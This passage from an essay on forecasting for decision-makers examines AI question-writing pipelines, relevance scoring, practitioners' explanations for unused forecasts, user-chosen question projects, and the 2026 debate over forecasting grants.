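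Conditional forecasts can be accurate and still mislead. If donors give to the treaty campaign mainly when a treaty already looks likely, treaties will be more common after large donations even if the donations achieve nothing. Researchers can't rerun history to check, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

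Forecasters also predict AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. This weakness is unfortunate because people who work on AI safety are, in Alexander's view, unusually willing to listen to forecasts.

### A system that writes and settles questions

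FutureSearch has also automated much of the work of writing questions, in order to test AI forecasters. Bosse and colleagues describe the process:

1. The system starts with a "seed" text. They used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.
2. An AI agent reads the seed, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. Without a search, models suggested events that were already impossible, such as a 2025 launch for a space mission that had moved to 2026.
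3. Another agent writes the resolution criteria, including definitions, exact dates and a source that will settle the question.
4. Separate agents rate the question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an AI agent could settle it. It must get the top rating on all three.
5. The system removes duplicates.
6. After the deadline, three agents look up the answer. If they disagree, a different model looks it up too.

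The agents drafted 14,073 questions in the fall of 2025, of which 1,499 were kept. An expert forecaster then settled a random 100 of these by hand. Three had no valid answer, and the agents had settled four wrongly, including two of those three. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the agents settle about 95% of the questions correctly, though the sample is small and the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous. By comparison, Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its human-written questions.

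Outside forecasters were a little harsher when they read 149 of the questions. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but its percentages and total imply 112.)

This is good evidence that AI can handle operationalization, which used to take up much of a question writer's time. But every question resolved within about three months and from public sources. The agents had trouble with websites that require filling in a form, and with obscure events that didn't happen. For a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, the agents found no news of it and wrongly took that as a no.

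Bosse and colleagues also wanted the questions to be "consequential", meaning that answering them should exercise skills that carry over to important uses. To check this, they had software group the questions by subject and a language model name the groups. The names included court cases, Gaza war diplomacy and Iran's nuclear program, though one group also included a question on whether the Toronto Maple Leafs would lead their hockey division on New Year's Eve. Most of the subjects are serious, but a serious subject doesn't guarantee that anyone can use the forecast.

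They describe no consultation with decision-makers. They treat decision-relevance as a secondary desirable quality because it depends on who is deciding and in what context, and that is a sensible choice for a benchmark.

The system's instructions can work against usefulness. They direct the AI agent to aim for questions with a probability between 30% and 70%, to change numerical thresholds to get there, and to prioritize this over staying faithful to the original question. One finished question is whether the US would record at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. If a health agency would change its plans only at 5,000 cases, a forecast about 2,000 wouldn't be enough for it to decide what to do. But if 5,000 cases were unlikely, the AI agent would have reason to lower the threshold.

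### Relevance as a quarter of the score

Hillebrandt (2026), in *Paper-to-Forecast*, presents a pipeline that uses FutureSearch's tools but draws its questions from research papers. AI agents pick out claims that events could prove false, turn them into questions, and score each question from 0 to 100 on six qualities. The priority score is:

0.25 × importance + 0.25 × neglectedness + 0.20 × tractability + 0.10 × (soon + sudden + sharp)

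Importance measures whether knowing the answer would change a policy or how someone allocates resources. Neglectedness is high if little research covers the question, and tractability is high if a meaningful forecast seems feasible. The last three measure whether the question resolves soon, whether the event would be sudden, and whether it could come without warning.

This pipeline is designed to measure relevance, but high scores for other qualities can make up for a lack of it. A question that scores 0 for importance and 100 for everything else gets 75, which is above the pass mark of 60 and qualifies it for the most computing effort. A question that scores 100 for importance and 40 for everything else gets 55 and fails. Sempere's ratings of Metaculus questions avoided this problem by multiplying the factors, so a question with no relevance scored zero.

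The order of the steps matters too. For a report on cybersecurity, the pipeline wrote 75 rough questions, discarded 60 for low quality before scoring any for importance, and made full forecasts for three.

An AI agent also has to guess the importance score without knowing who will read the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, even people who knew the experts' views well were poor at guessing which near-term questions those experts would find informative. There's no reason to assume a model does better with a reader it knows nothing about. The pipeline is cheap, at $15 to $30 for a run on six sources. Hillebrandt can't yet say how accurate its forecasts are because the questions have deadlines in late 2027.

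### What more could become cheap

Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, expects AI to help choose questions as well as answer them. He thinks AI may soon make it more than 100 times cheaper and faster to get a good forecast on any topic. Policy researchers could then ask exactly what they want to know, upload confidential documents, and get a detailed explanation with each forecast. He also expects AI to make cruxes easier to find, because it can make huge numbers of conditional forecasts that people would find tedious.

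The price has already fallen that far for ordinary questions, since $8 is less than a thousandth of what Alexander thought a human team would charge. Rosenberg has heard that decision-makers especially care about confidential documents, but the tournaments and benchmarks above don't test how much such documents improve a forecast.

Using AI to rate cruxes could save a lot, because people take a long time to rate them. Scoring all 75 questions from the Institute's interviews would take 151 forecasts (one of the ultimate question and two for each crux) and cost about $1,200 at $8 each. But about half of these are conditional forecasts, which AI has been worse at.

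Bosse and colleagues provide some evidence that AI can find useful smaller questions. For each of 500 questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one, and a model researched and forecast them. Another model's Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it was given these forecasts. Some of the gain may have come from doing more research, or from doing it two days later, when more news was available.

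Better accuracy also doesn't show that the subquestions would change a particular person's mind. When an AI system uses its own forecasts to find cruxes, it finds events that would change those forecasts. Superforecasters and worried experts disagreed about which questions were informative, so a system that forecasts like a superforecaster may pick the wrong cruxes for an official with different views. To find that official's cruxes, the system would need at least some of the probabilities to come from the official.

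In one respect, cheap forecasts reduce the need to choose questions carefully, because a bad question now wastes only $8. The agency with the stockpile could commission a thousand forecasts about epidemics for $8,000, far less than the $400,000 that a single useful one was worth. It would then need to find the few that matter among a thousand probabilities. Software could sort them only if it were given the agency's options and the cost of each.

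Some of that information might be in documents, such as the price in a budget. A language model could also conduct the interview that starts from the client's decision. But AI can't look up how much the agency's leaders would spend to prevent a death, which options they have privately ruled out, or what probability would persuade them to act, unless they have already worked these things out and told someone.

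## Whether better questions change decisions

Suppose the agency does tell someone its options and their costs. The stockpile costs $4 million and forecasters put the risk of an epidemic at 30%, so the agency should buy it. Whether it does depends on uptake, which is the decision-maker's actual use of a forecast. The forecast's value of $0.4 million assumed that the agency would always act on it. If its leaders ignore three forecasts out of four, the value falls to $0.1 million. Practitioners disagree about whether better questions would make leaders ignore fewer forecasts.

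### Two explanations for unused forecasts

The director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting projects for governments and AI companies, puts much of the blame on the questions. The director, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, complains that forecasters answer questions officials haven't asked. But officials can't easily supply better ones, because many don't know which risks they should be looking at. Developers of AI forecasting tools told the director that once a tool worked reasonably well, its users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

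If this is typical, an interviewer can't just ask officials what they need to know. They may find it easier to list the choices they will face this year, which is another reason to begin with the decision.

A good forecast can also fail to reach the minister. If an official puts a bare percentage into a briefing, the minister's private office or a senior colleague will probably send it back as too technical. The director worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. The director therefore thinks forecasting helps most at an earlier stage, when two colleagues who both said "likely" discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart and have to work out why. The director counts better reasoning as a success even if the final advice stays the same. That may be fair, but it makes success very hard to check, and better reasoning has no decision value unless it improves some later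 choice.

The director has a personal stake in this diagnosis. The Bank of England and a training team serving 50,000 UK officials both wanted the director's workshops, but no funder would pay for them, while platforms and research got tens of millions of dollars. The director concedes that the complaint may sound resentful.

The founder of Cultivate Labs, who has sold forecasting software for 20 years, thinks the main obstacle is office politics. When he reviewed his companies' work with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks, he found that no client had canceled because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. Those that left did so because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results. These problems are connected, since employees have little reason to forecast for leaders who won't use the forecasts. In his experience, managers welcome a forecast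 that supports their plans and ignore one that would require them to admit a mistake or give up some control.

This is a vendor's account of why customers left, and a customer who distrusts the forecasts may stop using them without complaining about accuracy. Leaders would also ignore a perfectly accurate forecast that had no bearing on their decisions, so the Swift Centre director's explanation could fit many of these cancellations just as well. But some of the founder's examples are hard to blame on the questions. He watched organizations ignore very accurate forecasts of budget overruns, launch dates and customer service failures, which they could presumably have acted on.

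To fix this, he proposes that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. Before seeing any forecast, the agency's leaders might sign a rule committing them to buy the stockpile if forecasters put the risk above 20%. To write the rule, they would have to work out the threshold, and they would see when a question wasn't worth asking. They also couldn't quietly disregard the forecast once it came in.

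However, a rule agreed in advance takes away the discretion that, by the founder's account, leaders are trying to protect, so the organizations that most need one may be the least willing to sign. Circumstances can also change after signing, for example if a cheap vaccine appears, so a sensible rule might let leaders depart from it if they explain why in writing. The founder says funders should pay people to study advance agreements, but names no organization that has tried one.

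His company has started to put forecasts inside a broader analysis of a few plausible futures, because a probability such as 63% on a narrow question rarely impresses decision-makers on its own. He thinks this makes forecasts harder to ignore but doesn't fully solve the incentive problem.

### Willing users and weak forecasts

Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster on Metaculus and other platforms, doubted that forecasts fail to affect decisions mainly because institutions are unwilling to use them, at least among effective altruist organizations. He thought forecasts matter when the questions bear on important decisions, the answers are accurate and trustworthy enough, and the decision-makers are willing to use them. He had seen willing organizations get forecasts that he wouldn't have trusted as a substantial input to an important decision.

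One example was the Metaculus tournament on AI progress that Sempere also criticized. Each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, who left few comments, and much of the work was extending trend lines. Lifland traced such results to three bottlenecks:

- **Creating important questions.** Many questions don't target a disagreement whose resolution would change what anyone does, or they need more expertise than forecasters have.
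- **Getting people to spend time on them.** Lifland spent several months forecasting every Metaculus question due to resolve within 18 months, because that was how to climb the leaderboard. He later decided that he should have researched a few important questions in depth.
- **Getting forecasters to collaborate.** When he shared his reasoning, other people moved toward his forecast and he lost his advantage, so he learned to keep quiet. But decision-makers need the reasoning in order to trust the number.

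A reader asked whether Lifland was too quick to set aside institutions' lack of interest, and what would stop the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using Metaculus if it wanted to. Lifland guessed that the CDC would get slightly decent forecasts on good but not great questions, which wouldn't be enough to change much. People inside an agency often disagree because they see the world differently, and he thought a forecast would sway them only if it addressed the crux of their disagreement and came from forecasters they had learned to trust. He concluded that helping interested institutions should come before recruiting more of them. He added that he might be wrong, and that better forecasts might attract interest.

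Another commenter replied that forecasts are often a poor input to a decision, but that all the other available inputs are too. This seems right, and it means a weak forecast can still be worth having if the alternative is one official's guess.

AI has since eased two of these bottlenecks. Developers can run an AI system on a dull question for as long as on an entertaining one, and the system has no need to hide its reasoning to protect a leaderboard position. The remaining bottlenecks are the choice of questions and leaders' willingness to listen.

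### When the user supplies the questions

If the choice of questions were the main problem, forecasts should change more decisions when their users choose the questions. A few projects have let users do this.

Researchers at GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, write forecasting questions about the programs it funds. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews 198 forecasts that had resolved, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. They were reasonably calibrated. For example, events that researchers had given a 10% to 20% chance happened 25% of the time. But some questions couldn't resolve on time because they depended on GiveWell's own future work. In January 2022, researchers gave a 60% chance that in April 2023 they would estimate a water chlorination program to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then, they had too little new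 data to update their estimate.

GiveWell then posted some of its questions publicly. Metaculus' *Forecast With GiveWell* (2024) offered $3,500 in prizes for comments, judged partly on whether they could shift or reinforce GiveWell's confidence in its own predictions. The winners brought up evidence new to GiveWell. One pointed out that boiling and the seasons might affect measurements of chlorine in household water, a possibility the researchers hadn't thought much about. GiveWell valued the comments but did not report changing any grants because of them. Many of the questions concerned grants it had already made, so the answers could mainly affect later grants.

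RAND, a US policy research organization, sponsored a student contest on Metaculus in late 2025. The 21 questions covered subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests and coups in Africa. Under the contest rules, RAND's judges rated comments partly on their usefulness to decision-makers (Metaculus, 2025). When RAND announced the winners, it did not report who had chosen the questions or whether anyone had used the forecasts.

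In 2024, RAND's research teams submitted topics from their projects to RAND's own forecasting platform, including Russian propaganda in Germany and China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools, and a US government client asked about security hotspots. RAND (2024) describes forecasts that would inform publications, proposed policies and decision-makers, but doesn't name a decision that changed. The program has since ended, after 409 questions and about 200,000 forecasts, according to RAND's archive of the platform.

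The most informative case is a tournament that the Czech think tank Czech Priorities ran between October 2022 and March 2023. It had 54 questions, almost all developed with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments. Each partner chose the topics most useful to it and attended a workshop to turn them into forecasting questions. Forecasters answered on a private Czech-language version of Metaculus, and each partner received a report with their probabilities and reasoning.

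Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* reports that only about a quarter of even the promising leads completed the process. A handful of partners had acted on the reports. One report concerned the redesign of debt relief, in a country where about 6% of people have debts in arrears. Another gave Slovakia's finance ministry the probabilities of extreme economic scenarios, which it had requested to check its own judgments. Other partners said they had used the forecasts, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of this. That admission makes the rest of the account more credible, although the organizers were assessing their own project.

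The project also suggests that a topic can be poor even when the user picks it. Partners who chose topics that were generally useful or supported their existing arguments usually had too little incentive to act on the answers. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* therefore recommends linking forecasts to analysis or strategy work already under way, and discussing a partner's needs before explaining what a forecasting question looks like. Otherwise, some partners might spend weeks developing questions they couldn't act on and come away disliking forecasting.

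The think tank's clearest example of influence came from outside the tournament. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the think tank's forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would reach the Czech Republic. Staff turned the estimate into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people, and built a study of integration policy around them. Several ministries used the study when designing housing, education and employment programs. Widely circulated estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands, but more than 430,000 people came.

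A gap that large could easily change how many school places or homes a government plans for, though nobody knows what the ministries would have done without the study. Czech Priorities doesn't report who proposed the question. The ministries got planning scenarios in a policy study rather than a probability alone, which is close to what the Swift Centre's director and Cultivate Labs' founder would advise.

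### A decade of grants

Open Philanthropy made forecasting an official focus area in early 2024. Its main goal was to help forecasting fulfill its promise as a way to improve high-stakes decisions (Tereick, 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). The new team wanted to fund work that would get more decision-makers to use forecasting, as well as accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their choices.

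By then Open Philanthropy had been funding forecasting for eight years, and some earlier grants had similar aims. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, records nearly $8 million for two platforms to help answer policymakers' questions (*Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*). The largest grant in the table below, made to the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, was meant to advance the science of forecasting and make forecasting more relevant to high-stakes policy decisions (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*).

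| Date | Recipient | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Philip Tetlock, University of Pennsylvania | $0.50M | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2021 | University of Maryland intelligence laboratory | $7.99M | Good Ventures |
| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5.50M | Good Ventures |
| December 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | $6.31M | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | $3.00M | Good Ventures |
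| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2.75M | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | $10.08M | Open Philanthropy |

These seven grants total about $36 million. A little over half went to building or improving platforms, and most of the rest to research. This fits the Swift Centre director's complaint that funders favored platforms and research over work inside institutions, though some of the recipients also work with decision-makers.

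Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later planned to spend another $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* asked for forecasts that would be "action-guiding". It warned that even a consequential forecast can fail to guide action, since few people would know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%.

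On February 25, 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer of them. The fund became inactive on March 30, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the grants worked.

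### The 2026 dispute over funding

Soon afterwards, a forecaster who had ranked first on the platform Manifold for about a year published an essay urging effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so he was arguing against his own interest.

He estimated roughly that the community had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He accepted that funders should sometimes make risky bets, but argued that they must stop when the bets fail. He said other causes had gotten hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saved about 200,000 lives through malaria charity, but he knew of almost no case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He thought people kept funding forecasting because it was fun and had become part of their culture. He also thought they should have started with a problem,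 instead of starting with forecasting and looking for problems to apply it to.

Cultivate Labs' founder mostly accepted that decisions hadn't changed but defended the spending. He said that getting a meeting with the right US officials can require hiring former senior officials, and that contracts take months, so $8 million doesn't buy much. He has an interest too, since his company built and ran the platform that RAND took over from the University of Maryland laboratory. The Swift Centre's director agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and research, but corrected the essay's claim that the Swift Centre had received millions.

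Josh Rosenberg, whose Forecasting Research Institute received more than $16 million of the grants in the table, gave the fullest reply. He said the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, as well as research at US and UK agencies. He said the institute had also advised senior US national security officials. He could share few details because most of this work was confidential.

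Rosenberg's best public example involves Coefficient Giving. In the Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that disagreements about AI's impact had little to do with progress on those benchmarks. Rosenberg was told that these findings helped prompt Coefficient Giving to offer grants for better benchmarks, and the funder's public call for proposals cites the tournament.

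This is an example of forecasting research affecting a decision, though the decision-maker also funded the Institute and might have acted anyway. The finding that benchmark scores weren't cruxes was useful because it showed that people were measuring the wrong things, which supports the case for choosing questions carefully.

Rosenberg argued that critics should compare the Institute with think tanks and with public-goods research such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to trace. He cited mentions of the Institute's work in major policy reports and newspapers. The essay's author replied that such benefits can be measured, though it is hard. He wanted the Institute to estimate how much each decision was worth and how much its work had raised the chance of the better choice. He also offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private cases.

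The calculation he asked for could support either side. If a decision has $1 billion at stake, work that raises the chance of making the better choice by one percentage point is worth $10 million, about as much as the Institute's 2025 grant. But nobody can observe a one-point shift, and the essay's author distrusts arguments that multiply small percentages by large numbers, because people are bad at estimating small percentages.

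Forecasts that influence decisions can also do harm. One critic worried that superforecasters greatly underestimate the risk of extinction from AI, and that their forecasts might therefore have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists tend to agree on the biological and cybersecurity risks his team had mostly worked on. Their agreement is reassuring only if the specialists are right, and he acknowledges that both groups have often underestimated AI progress.

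Rosenberg said the impact of forecasting research was still far short of what he had long hoped for. He thought efforts to make it directly useful to decision-makers had mostly begun in the last few years. In his experience, the most helpful forecasts are often conditional ones about policies, such as estimates of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

In the discussion, a researcher who works on a different forecasting platform, one for social science, suggested pooling the private cases to estimate their combined value. The researcher knew of no randomized trial testing whether forecasts change decisions, and was planning one.
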